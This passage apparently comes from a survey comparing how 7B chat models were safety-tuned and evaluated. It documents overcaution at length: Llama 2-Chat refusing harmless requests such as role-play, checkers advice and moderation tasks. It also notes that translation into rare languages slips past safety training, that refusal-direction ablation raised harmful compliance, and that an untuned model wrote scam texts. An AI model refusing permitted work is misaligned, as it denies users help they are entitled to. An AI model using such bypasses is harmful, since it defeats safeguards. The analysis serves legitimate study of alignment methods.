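Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, collecting new comparisons as the model improved. The first four used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains, as in SFT, on the one the reward model scores highest. After the fourth version, Meta added PPO, running it for 200 to 400 iterations starting from the rejection-sampled model.

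Only the 70B model generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models, including the 7B, trained on answers selected from its output, so Llama 2-Chat 7B learned partly by imitating a model ten times its size. Touvron and colleagues left studying the effect of this to later work.

The last technique was context distillation. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt and recorded the model's answer. It then trained the model to give that answer to the same prompt without the instruction, so that the model would behave as if the instruction were always there. Meta also wrote instructions for particular risks, with a template for the answer, and these raised safety scores more than the general instruction.

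Context distillation could also make answers worse. One user asked why people assumed they liked fried chicken. Without the safety instruction, the model suggested several reasons, including cultural associations. With the instruction, it mainly warned against making assumptions based on race. Meta therefore used the technique only on adversarial prompts and, to protect answers that were already good, kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. This filter did not check helpfulness, so a vaguer answer could still pass if it scored higher for safety.

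### The 7B scores before and after tuning

Meta ran TruthfulQA and ToxiGen on its 7B models and on two competitors of the same size, Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute and MPT from MosaicML. All scores below are percentages. The TruthfulQA score is the share of written answers that were both truthful and informative.

| 7B model | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, tuned | ToxiGen, base | ToxiGen, tuned |
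|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 33.29 | 57.04 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| Falcon | 25.95 | 28.03 | 14.53 | 7.89 |
| MPT | 29.13 | 29.99 | 22.32 | 16.33 |

Tuning raised Llama 2 7B's TruthfulQA score by almost 24 points, compared with about 2 for Falcon and 1 for MPT. Llama 2-Chat 7B scored higher than the 70B base model (50.18). Toxicity fell in all three families, but only Llama 2's fell to zero.

Llama 2-Chat's share of truthful answers rose from 39.53% to 60.59%, and its share of informative answers rose from 93.02% to 96.45%, so its combined score did not improve because it avoided questions. Falcon's share of truthful answers also rose, from 29.01% to 41.00%, but its share of informative answers fell from 96.08% to 85.68%, which cancelled most of the gain in its combined score. MPT became slightly less truthful and slightly more informative.

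The toxicity score of zero should be interpreted more cautiously. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) took stereotypes from ToxiGen's toxic sentences and wrote 1,792 harmless sentence openings that might elicit them. The prompts used names associated with different groups without mentioning the groups. When asked to complete one of them, "Mohammed got into the plane to ____", Llama 2-Chat 7B declined, saying that it was not appropriate to refer to harmful or violent acts.

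Chehbouni and colleagues gave each model every prompt three times and labelled the answers by hand. Llama 2-Chat 7B gave almost no harmful answers, but it refused 19% of the time for safety reasons. Another 3% of its answers were "harmful refusals", in which the explanation made a harmful association. The older base model LLaMA 1 7B never refused, and 6% of its answers were harmful. The researchers then trained the same kind of toxicity classifier that Meta used, and it rated all the outputs as non-toxic, including the polite but prejudiced refusals. A ToxiGen score of 0.00 therefore shows that openly toxic text had disappeared, but some of the associations behind it remained.

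### What the comparison with Falcon and MPT leaves open

The Falcon and MPT results show that turning a base model into an assistant does not by itself make it much more truthful or remove toxic output. They do not show which part of Meta's pipeline explains Llama 2-Chat's better results, because Llama 2-Chat had a different base model and different example answers, and its tuning also used over a million human comparisons, two reward models, PPO and context distillation. Falcon and MPT are also not a clean test of SFT without safety data, because Touvron and colleagues do not describe the data used to tune them.

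Meta reported TruthfulQA and ToxiGen results only for the base and finished models, which makes it harder to tell what each tuning stage contributed. It also released only these two versions, so outsiders cannot run the tests on an SFT checkpoint. The TruthfulQA gain may come partly from training on the 70B model's answers and partly from the annotators, whom Meta had asked for truthful as well as harmless answers.

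Meta made a narrower comparison between two intermediate checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage and one without, and scored their answers with its reward models. The adversarial prompts raised the safety scores, especially at the bottom of the range, and left the helpfulness scores about the same. In a separate example from the model's wider development, an early SFT version wrote a scam email asking for $10,000, while the final version declined and suggested honest ways to communicate.

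### Adding safety data in steps

Meta also trained six versions of the model on the same helpfulness data, about 0.9 million samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples. Touvron and colleagues say that the safety data belonged to the RLHF stage, but they trained each version from the base model for two epochs, following their SFT recipe. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of the data than about the effect of PPO. They do not say which model size they used.

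The average safety score rose substantially as the amount of safety data increased, and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the model already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline.

All the scores here come from Meta's own reward models, which were trained on the same kind of annotation as the training data. They would therefore tend to reward whatever Meta's guidelines favoured, including excessive caution. Meta compared its reward models with human ratings on a seven-point scale and found good overall agreement, but large changes in the answers to particular prompts can disappear in an average.

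In one example, a user asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, an event where people insult a guest for fun. The model trained with 10% of the safety data supplied a joke and scored 0.18 for safety and 0.66 for helpfulness. With 25%, it objected to the request but still offered a few milder jokes, scoring 0.91 for safety and 0.48 for helpfulness. With all the safety data, it gave no jokes, and its helpfulness score fell to 0.38.

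Another prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice after work. The version trained without safety data accepted cheerfully and scored 0.84 for helpfulness and 0.58 for safety. The version trained on all the safety data declined, objecting to the word "abomination" for pineapple on pizza, and scored 0.04 for helpfulness and 0.70 for safety. The safety reward model thus gave a pointless refusal a higher score than a harmless answer. A rise in the average safety score may therefore partly reflect false refusals as well as better handling of dangerous requests.

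### Human raters and red teams

Meta checked its reward models against human judgement. It collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, 1,351 of them single messages and 623 longer conversations. Three raters scored each answer, and a majority decided whether it violated the safety guidelines. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than its competitors' at every size. ChatGPT and Falcon had the next lowest rates, followed by MPT and Vicuna. All the models committed more violations in longer conversations. Llama 2-Chat did worst on unqualified advice, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional".

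Touvron and colleagues warn that their content standards probably favoured their own models. The system prompts may also have improved Llama 2-Chat's ranking in Meta's human evaluations. Llama 2-Chat, ChatGPT and Falcon received a long instruction to be safe and avoid harmful content, while MPT and Vicuna received short prompts that did not mention safety.

Raters also compared the helpfulness of the models' answers to about 4,000 ordinary prompts. Llama 2-Chat 7B beat MPT's 7B chat model on 60% of them, so its safety training had not made it a poor assistant by 2023 standards.

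Meta also ran red-team exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. More than 350 people took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. For each version, Meta counted the prompts per person per hour that produced a violation. Over several rounds, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7B model.

This is evidence of progress against skilled attackers, which a fixed set of prompts cannot provide. But Meta fed the results of each exercise back into training, so later testers faced a model that had trained on earlier attacks. On average, each new model resisted 90% of the prompts that had succeeded in the previous exercise. People with very different methods might have found weaknesses faster.

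### The cost in false refusals

Meta measured false refusals in the versions trained with different amounts of safety data, using a classifier it had trained to detect them. On ordinary prompts from its helpfulness tests, the rate rose with the amount of safety data from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. Meta also wrote 210 borderline prompts that looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request for a "bomb drink" for a party. On these, the rate rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 refusals to 57. Even 15% is high, which suggests that the additional safety data caused only part of the problem.

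These two results explain how average helpfulness could stay steady while some users found the model exasperating. Prompts with alarming words are a small part of ordinary use, so they barely affect the average, but a novelist or a nurse may write them every day.

*XSTest* independently tested Llama 2-Chat 70B, with and without its original system prompt, on 250 safe prompts and 200 similar but unsafe ones. The researchers labelled the answers by hand. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, later tested the 7B model in both conditions and searched its answers for refusal phrases. They used OKTest, a set of harmless questions, and 66 of the safe XSTest prompts, chosen because the 7B model was especially likely to refuse them.

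| Model and prompts | Measure | With system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, 250 safe prompts | Full refusal | 38% | 14% |
| 70B, 250 safe prompts | Partial refusal | 21.6% | 15.6% |
| 70B, 200 unsafe prompts | Full refusal | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| 7B, 66 hard safe prompts | Refusal | 95.5% | 86.4% |
| 7B, OKTest | Refusal | 61% | 41% |

For the 70B model, the system prompt raised the rate of full refusals by 24 percentage points on safe prompts but only 2 points on unsafe ones. Without it, the model fully refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts and partly refused the rest. The original prompt made the model much less useful for a very small gain in safety. Meta removed the prompt after this and other criticism.

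Many false refusals remained because the tuned parameters had not changed. Without the system prompt, the 70B model still fully refused 60% of safe prompts that put violent words in a clearly harmless setting, such as a video game. It explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers. *XSTest* attributes such errors to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. The likely cause is safety data in which these words rarely appear in harmless requests, though Meta's data is not public. GPT-4 also fully refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts but only 6.4% of the safe ones, so safety did not require this many false refusals.

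Experiments on the 7B model's internals help explain why false refusals are hard to remove. Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and a second direction from harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse. Erasing the second direction almost eliminated false refusals, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. The two directions overlapped. When the researchers removed the overlap from the second direction before erasing it, compliance with harmful requests was only 3.1%, while compliance with OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless requests, rose from 14.8% to 65.6%. True and false refusals in Llama 2-Chat 7B therefore share part of a mechanism, but false refusals can be reduced while largely preserving true ones.

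Later Llama models refuse far fewer harmless requests. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 tuned models to take on a persona, such as a Black person or a Christian, and then label short texts. Llama 2-Chat 7B refused 8.87% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another, 30.08% of requests to rate politeness, and 76.54% of requests to rate offensiveness. The last task requires a model to read offensive text but not to write any, and refusing it this often would make the model nearly useless for content moderation. For Llama 3.1 8B, released a year after Llama 2, the three rates were 0.04%, 0.16% and 6.12%.

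## Mistral 7B, Mistral Instruct and Zephyr: tuning aimed at helpfulness

Meta worked on safety at almost every stage of tuning Llama 2. In the autumn of 2023, Mistral AI and Hugging Face each tuned Mistral 7B, a base model the same size as Llama 2 7B, mainly to be helpful. Mistral AI, a French company, released the base model together with a tuned version, Mistral 7B Instruct. A few weeks later, researchers at Hugging Face built Zephyr on the same base model. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) report in *Mistral 7B* that the base model outscored Llama 2 13B on every benchmark they ran.

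### The tuning of Mistral Instruct

Jiang and colleagues describe the tuning of Mistral Instruct in a few sentences. They trained the base model on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, without proprietary data or "training tricks", and presented the result as a "simple and preliminary demonstration". They do not name the datasets or mention preference optimisation. Tunstall and colleagues, who compared Zephyr with Mistral Instruct, list Mistral Instruct's method as SFT in one table and leave it blank in another.

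This light tuning produced a good assistant for its size. Mistral Instruct scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, against 6.27 for Llama 2-Chat 7B and 6.65 for the 13B version. When people voted online between anonymous answers, they preferred Mistral Instruct 5,020 times and Llama 2-Chat 13B 4,143 times.

Mistral AI states in the model card for *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1* that the model does "not have any moderation mechanisms" and that the company hopes to work with the community on ways to add guardrails. According to the news site 404 Media, Mistral AI added a similar notice to its release page some time after the researcher Paul Röttger posted on Twitter about the model's answers.

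The notice may mean only that no filter checks the model's output. Because of the notice, and because Mistral AI's paper doesn't mention safety tuning, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* that Mistral AI released the model without safety-specific fine-tuning. They are probably right, but the training data could still have contained refusals, since many public conversation datasets of the time consisted of ChatGPT's answers, and ChatGPT often declined requests.

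### A system prompt in place of safety training

Jiang and colleagues offered an optional four-sentence system prompt instead of safety training. It instructs the model to assist "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content. With this prompt, Mistral Instruct declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test. They give no refusal rate without the prompt, so the result does not show how much the prompt increased refusals.

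They also measured how the prompt affected chat quality. Over ten runs, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.84 without a prompt to 6.58 with Mistral's prompt and 6.38 with the longer prompt Meta wrote for Llama 2. The scores varied by only 0.05 to 0.07 between runs, which is too little to explain either drop.

The paper's only example for false refusals is a question about how to kill a Linux process. Mistral Instruct answered it correctly with the safety prompt, while Llama 2-Chat 13B declined with Meta's prompt. Both models answered correctly without system prompts. One question cannot establish a false refusal rate, and a model that declines every unsafe request may well decline some harmless ones too.

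Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt. Llama 2-Chat 70B still refused almost all unsafe prompts without one, because Meta had trained the refusals into its parameters. Mistral Instruct had no comparable training. Mistral AI later offered the same system prompt as a setting for customers who use its models online. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* documentation now marks the setting as deprecated and recommends a separate moderation tool with adjustable categories and thresholds.

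Another experiment suggests that Mistral Instruct could recognise harmful requests, and so had most of the knowledge it needed to refuse them, even though it had no training in declining them. Jiang and colleagues asked the model to classify prompts and answers as acceptable or as belonging to a harmful category, such as fraud or hateful content. On a balanced set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, 99.4% of those it labelled acceptable were acceptable, and it recognised 95.6% of the acceptable ones. The researchers compiled the test set themselves, so these figures may overstate the model's accuracy.

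### Zephyr's supervised fine-tuning

Tunstall and colleagues wanted to build a good assistant without paying people to write or compare answers. They used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger one. For SFT, they trained on UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They first trained a model on the whole collection. It made capitalisation mistakes and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation errors, which affected about 5% of the data, then filtered the dialogues for helpfulness and removed replies with such phrases, leaving about 200,000 dialogues. They trained the final model on these for one epoch (one pass through the data).

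The phrases they removed resemble the openings of ChatGPT's refusals. In the model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the developers report that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but warn that the model is therefore "likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so". The filtering probably weakened refusal, but by an unknown amount, because they do not report how many refusals of harmful requests the filters removed or how often a model trained on the unfiltered data would have refused.

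Tunstall and colleagues also state that their work does not consider safety, including whether the model produces harmful output or gives illegal advice. They leave this to future work because suitable synthetic safety data would be harder to curate.

### How UltraFeedback ranks answers

For preference optimisation, Zephyr's developers used UltraFeedback, a dataset annotated by GPT-4 instead of people. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to Pythia 12B and included all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. They also added a randomly chosen instruction, such as one about being truthful, to each prompt to make the answers more varied.

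GPT-4 then scored each of the four answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It followed written criteria for each score and had to give a reason. It processed the four answers together, which was meant to keep the scoring consistent.

UltraFeedback's four criteria do not include harmlessness. In an invented example, a refusal to help with a scam might score 1 each for instruction following and helpfulness and 5 each for truthfulness and honesty, an average of 3. An answer that writes the scam could score 4 on every criterion and be preferred. GPT-4 might mark that answer down for harm, but the criteria do not require it to. Later experiments found that training on UltraFeedback can erode refusal.

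### Preference optimisation with DPO

Tunstall and colleagues turned each set of four answers into one pair. They used the answer with the highest average score as the preferred one. They drew the rejected answer at random from the other three, rather than always taking the worst, to make the pairs more varied and harder to tell apart. They then trained the SFT model with DPO for three epochs, with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

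In the model card's training log, Hugging Face reports the average value of $\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y)$ on pairs held back from training, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since SFT. By the end of training, the average was −4.52 for preferred answers and −8.32 for rejected ones. Dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ gives log-probability changes of about −45 and −83, so both kinds of answer had become less probable, the rejected ones more so. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. The lost probability moves to answers outside the pair, so DPO may change behaviour that no one ranked.

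The model also overfitted. Its loss on the training pairs fell below 0.01, while its loss on the held-out pairs fell to 0.50 early in the first epoch and then rose to 0.75. This final loss is worse than DPO's starting value of 0.69, even though the final model ranked 78% of the held-out pairs correctly. A few pairs ranked wrongly by a wide margin can have this effect, since a margin of 5 in the wrong direction adds about 5 to the total loss. The extra epochs did not harm chat quality, which surprised the researchers. A version with one epoch of DPO scored 7.00 on MT-Bench, and the final model, with three, scored 7.34.

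### Scores before and after tuning

Tunstall and colleagues emphasise the comparison between Zephyr and other tuned models, but the base model's scores are also needed to see what tuning changed. The table includes three tests of knowledge and reasoning: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a text; and ARC, a set of difficult school science questions.

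| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 6.67 (with URIAL) | 60.1 | 81.3 | 55.5 | Not reported |
| Mistral Instruct | 6.84 | 55.38 | 75.63 | 54.52 | 56.28 |
| Zephyr | 7.34 | 61.44 | 84.52 | 62.03 | 57.44 |

The base model's MT-Bench score comes from Zhao and colleagues, who measured it with the URIAL prompt. Their score for Mistral Instruct almost matches the one in the table, so the figures seem comparable. By this measure, the tuning of Mistral Instruct achieved little more than a good prompt did for the base model. Zephyr's gain over the prompted base model was 0.67, about four times Mistral Instruct's.

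The base model's other scores come from Jiang and colleagues, who used their own testing software. They gave the model no worked examples for HellaSwag and ARC, while the Open LLM Leaderboard, the source of the tuned models' scores, gives 10 for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC. MMLU is the fairest comparison because both sources used five examples. On MMLU, Zephyr scores 1.3 points above the base model and Mistral Instruct scores almost 5 points below it. Most of Zephyr's 6-point lead over Mistral Instruct therefore reflects knowledge that Mistral Instruct had lost or could no longer apply in this format, and tuning taught Zephyr few new facts, if any.

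Tuning may have made Zephyr worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Hugging Face reports 12.74% for Zephyr, and Jiang and colleagues report 52.2% for the base model. The base model had an easier test, with eight worked examples and a majority vote over eight attempts, so the true loss is probably smaller than the 40-point gap between these scores.

Zephyr's TruthfulQA score needs more caution than the others. Cui and colleagues included TruthfulQA's questions among UltraFeedback's prompts and used the test's reference answers to help GPT-4 judge honesty. Tunstall and colleagues do not mention removing these questions before training. Zephyr may therefore have learned from the same questions it was later tested on, which makes its lead over Llama 2-Chat 70B much less impressive. Training on UltraFeedback can't be the only way to reach such a score, since Mistral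 Instruct came within about a point of Zephyr and appeared before the UltraFeedback paper. But Mistral AI did not name its training datasets, which could contain the same questions.

### What SFT and DPO each contributed

Tunstall and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch per step. They scored the resulting models on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval, which reports how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 805 questions.

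| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07% |

The model trained with DPO alone did not learn the chat template. In one example, it answered a riddle about a race correctly, then kept printing new-turn markers with no text between them. SFT taught the model the basic form of a conversation and accounted for most of the final score, but the SFT model's 6.64 is no better than the base model's score with URIAL.

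A second round of SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers lowered both the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores, whereas DPO on the same dataset raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36. This suggests that the model benefited from the contrast between better and worse answers. Tunstall and colleagues describe DPO as giving a large increase on both tests, but the AlpacaEval gain is only 0.42 points, well within the standard error of about 1.2, so the evidence for DPO's benefit in this experiment comes from MT-Bench.

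GPT-4 ranked the answers in UltraFeedback and also scored both chat tests. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. Some of Zephyr's improvement may therefore come from fitting the biases in GPT-4's scoring. They did not test any of the four versions for refusal, so the experiment cannot show which stage affected safety.

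### A similar recipe on Gemma

In 2024 Hugging Face applied a similar recipe to Google's Gemma 7B to produce Zephyr 7B Gemma. It used far less data than for the original Zephyr, with SFT on about 10,000 dialogues and DPO on about 7,000 prompts. GPT-4 had again ranked the answers. As with the original, the developers state that they did not align the model to human preferences for safety.

Zephyr-Gemma scored 7.81 on MT-Bench, well above the 6.38 of Google's tuned version of Gemma 7B and also above the original Zephyr. On IFEval's checkable instructions, it scored the lowest of the three, with 28.76 against 38.01 for Google's version and 43.81 for the original Zephyr. A model can evidently write answers that GPT-4 rates highly while often missing a word limit or a required format. "Helpfulness" in these projects mostly means what MT-Bench measures.

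The recipe worked on a second base model, at least by that standard. But the training data changed along with the base model, so it is unclear whether the difference between the two Zephyrs comes from Gemma or from the smaller datasets.

### Measuring tuning's contribution to one answer

Benchmark scores average over many answers. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, developed a way to estimate how much tuning contributes to a model's response to a single prompt. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which adds its output to the running activations. The method runs the tuned model and, at every layer, also gives the current activations $\mathbf{h}_l$ to the same layer of the base model. The tuned layer's output then splits into two parts:

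$$\mathbf{p}_l=f_l^{\text{base}}(\mathbf{h}_l),\qquad \mathbf{t}_l=f_l^{\text{tuned}}(\mathbf{h}_l)-f_l^{\text{base}}(\mathbf{h}_l)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_l$ is what the base layer would have added, and $\mathbf{t}_l$ is the difference that tuning made. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, compares their sums over all layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins:

$$\text{TuCo}=\frac{\lVert\sum_l \mathbf{t}_l\rVert_1}{\lVert\sum_l \mathbf{p}_l\rVert_1+\lVert\sum_l \mathbf{t}_l\rVert_1}$$

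Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the base part has size 9 and the tuning part size 1, TuCo is 0.1. The tuning part affects behaviour. When the researchers made it 25% larger in Llama 2-Chat 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%.

Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo on chat prompts and on extracts from web pages. They report an AUC, the probability that a random chat prompt has a higher TuCo than a random extract, so 0.5 would be chance. The AUC was 1.0 for Llama 2-Chat 7B, 0.98 for the first Mistral Instruct, 0.93 for Google's tuned Gemma and only 0.63 for Zephyr-Gemma.

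Google's tuned Gemma and Zephyr-Gemma share a base model, so the gap between them must come largely from how their developers tuned them. The contribution of Zephyr-Gemma's tuning differs little between conversations and web pages. The AUC does not show whether that contribution is small for both or large for both. The test did not include the original Zephyr.

Similarly, tuning usually contributed less when the researchers translated harmful requests from English into Swahili or Malayalam, which are rare on the web. The AUC for telling the English requests from the translated ones was 1.0 for Llama 2-Chat 7B, 0.98 for Google's tuned Gemma and 0.76 for Zephyr-Gemma. This may help explain why translating a harmful request can get it past safety training.

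TuCo measures the size of tuning's effect, not its direction, so a large contribution from tuning is not evidence that a model has learned to refuse. Llama 2-Chat and Mistral Instruct have almost the same AUC on chat and web text, although Meta trained its model extensively for safety and Mistral AI apparently did not.

### Answers to harmful requests

Tunstall and colleagues published a few of the model's answers to adversarial prompts before and after DPO. Asked to write a scam text message, the SFT model wrote one promising $50,000 in exchange for bank details. The DPO model wrote one offering a free iPhone for the same details, then added that the message was fake and for educational purposes. Asked to "roast" the user, the SFT model produced insults, while the DPO model gave constructive criticism. DPO made the answers more polite, but the scam message was still usable. The researchers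 suggest that adding red-team examples to the DPO data would improve safety.

A model without safety training still refuses some requests. Taraghi and colleagues gave 330 harmful prompts to a later release of Mistral Instruct, and a judge model rated 55% of the answers safe, compared with 84% to 94% for tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Mistral Instruct's rate ranged from 93% for child abuse content to 13% for malware. Some of this behaviour may come from pretraining, since base models also refuse some requests, and some may come from refusals in the public instruction data.

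Zephyr's developers improved the model's conversation in a few hours of training that did not encourage it to refuse more often, and they found that removing refusal-like text helped. A better chat score is therefore no reason to expect safer answers, and developers who want a model to refuse have to train it to do so separately.

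## Gemma 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, and one refusal test across five families

Google released Gemma 7B and Alibaba released Qwen1.5 7B in early 2024. Both companies disclosed much less about safety tuning than Meta, which documented its own in detail, or Zephyr's developers, who explained why they left safety out. Outsiders can still test how the tuned models respond to harmful requests and compare them with the other three families.

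### How Google tuned Gemma 7B

According to *Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind pretrained the 7B model on 6 trillion tokens of mostly English text. It used simple rules and trained classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content and some personal information. Meta, in contrast, had left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data.

Tuning began with SFT on English prompts and answers, some written by people and some generated by models. To choose the training data, the researchers had a test model answer prompts, then had a larger model compare its answers with those of a baseline model. They used separate sets of prompts for instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. They chose the final data to improve helpfulness while limiting harmful output and invented facts.

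The researchers removed unsafe or toxic answers from the generated data. They also included examples of hedging and refusal to discourage the model from making things up, and found that factuality scores rose without other scores falling. These examples teach a model to decline when it does not know the answer, which is a different skill from declining to help with a crime.

After SFT, the researchers applied RLHF. They trained a reward model on human raters' comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised the SFT model with what they call "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm", which they do not describe. They also do not disclose how many examples they used, what share concerned safety, or what they told the raters to prefer. Taraghi and colleagues point out that Google describes no specific safety tuning for Gemma and says only that safety was one consideration in choosing the data.

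### Gemma's safety scores

Google published few safety results for the base model. One test checked whether it had memorised private information. The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of 10,000 documents from each part of the training data and checked whether its output exactly matched the next 50. It had memorised some personal data, such as names or email addresses, but nothing that Google's detection tool classed as sensitive.

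The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA is the only benchmark with a score for both versions. The base model scored 44.8 and the first tuned release 44.84, so tuning seems to have made no difference. But Hugging Face tested the base model and Google tested the tuned one, and a difference in set-up could hide a small gain or loss.

Google released an updated tuned model, version 1.1, within a few months. The table gives Google's results for both releases and for the second release of Mistral Instruct. BBQ tests social bias with questions about people from different groups. The text contains the answer in one version of the test but not in the ambiguous version, where the model should say that the answer is missing.

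| Test | Gemma 7B tuned, first release | Gemma 7B tuned, version 1.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity (lower is better) | 7.90 | 8.04 | 8.44 |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 39.59 | 38.75 | 61.77 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 44.84 | 45.34 | 48.54 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 92.54 | 86.06 | 97.53 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | 71.99 | 85.08 | 84.45 |

Gemma has a clear advantage over Mistral Instruct only on ToxiGen, and that score is hard to interpret. Google's figure for tuned Gemma is almost twice Meta's for untuned Llama 2 7B (21.25), which suggests that the two companies scored the test differently. Google does not explain its scoring method.

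The BBQ scores changed most between the two releases. Version 1.1 scored 13 points higher when the text contained the answer and 6 points lower when it did not. This would happen if the first release too often replied that it could not tell, and the update made the model more likely to give a definite answer.

None of these tests measures refusal. Qi and colleagues found that unsafe answers fell steeply from the base version of Gemma to the tuned one, and this remains the best evidence of how tuning changed its refusals.

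### Gemma against Mistral Instruct

Google also asked human raters to compare Gemma's answers with those of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 on about 400 prompts that tested "basic safety protocols". Raters preferred the first Gemma release in 42.9% of comparisons and Mistral in 26.9%, and rated 30.2% as ties. With ties split evenly, Gemma's win rate was 58%. Version 1.1 raised this to 63.5%. The 95% confidence intervals for the two releases do not overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Google does not say what it changed.

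Version 1.1 of the smaller Gemma 2B beat Mistral on safety, with a win rate of 60.1%, but lost to it on about 1,000 prompts for writing, coding and other instructions, with a win rate of 45%. The raters therefore did not simply favour the more capable assistant on safety.

These win rates are still weak evidence of how often either model gives dangerous help. A rater may prefer the more polite of two refusals, or the vaguer of two harmful answers. Google published neither the prompts nor the raters' instructions, and it was testing its own product.

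### What Alibaba disclosed about Qwen1.5 7B Chat

Alibaba's Qwen team announced models of 0.5 to 110 billion parameters in *Introducing Qwen1.5* (2024), with a base and a chat version at each size. The team reports that it aligned the chat models with human preferences using techniques such as DPO and PPO. It expands DPO as "Direct Policy Optimization", apparently a slip for Direct Preference Optimization.

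The announcement gives no other details about the tuning. It does not specify the order of the two methods, whether every model size received both, who wrote the example answers, who ranked the preference pairs, or whether any of the data concerned harmful requests.

The published scores measure usefulness. Qwen1.5 7B Chat averaged 7.60 on MT-Bench over three runs, higher than Zephyr and Google's tuned Gemma and about level with the second Mistral Instruct. It won 13.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of AlpacaEval.

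For the base model, Alibaba reports tests of knowledge and reasoning instead, including 61.0 on MMLU and 62.5 on the school mathematics test GSM8K. Alibaba ran different tests on the base and chat versions, so its figures can't show what tuning changed.

The announcement has no results for harmful requests, toxicity or TruthfulQA. Its closest result to a refusal test comes from RGB, which tests answering from retrieved documents. In one part of RGB, the documents do not contain the answer and the model should decline. Qwen1.5 7B Chat did so 25% of the time in English, compared with 47% for GPT-4 Turbo. This measures how often the model declines to answer for lack of information, not whether it would refuse a harmful request such as writing a scam email.

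Alibaba disclosed more about the tuning of its later Qwen2.5 models. Taraghi and colleagues report that the company selected the tuning data with truthfulness, safety and reduced bias in mind. It is unknown whether it had done the same for Qwen1.5.

### The topics and judge of SORRY-Bench

With SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues put the same requests to 56 models and used one judge for all of them.

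SORRY-Bench bases its topics on the harm categories of ten earlier test sets. The researchers split the vague categories and had GPT-4 sort the old requests into the new ones. When requests did not fit, four of the researchers revised the categories, and they repeated this until all four were satisfied. The earlier sets contained roughly three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm, whereas SORRY-Bench gives every topic equal weight.

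| Area | Topics | Requests | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5 | 50 | Threats, libel |
| Help with crimes or other legal wrongs | 19 | 190 | Fraud, harassment, child-related crimes |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | 150 | Erotica, extremist content, promotion of a religion |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | 50 | Medical and legal advice |

Many developers want their models to handle some of the requests in the last two areas. On average, the 56 models fulfilled 74% to 80% of the requests for legal advice and for promotion of religious or ethical beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of all requests, compared with 11% for an earlier version of GPT-3.5, partly because OpenAI had decided to allow more discussion of sensitive topics. Xie and colleagues therefore caution that a model that fulfils fewer requests is not necessarily safer.

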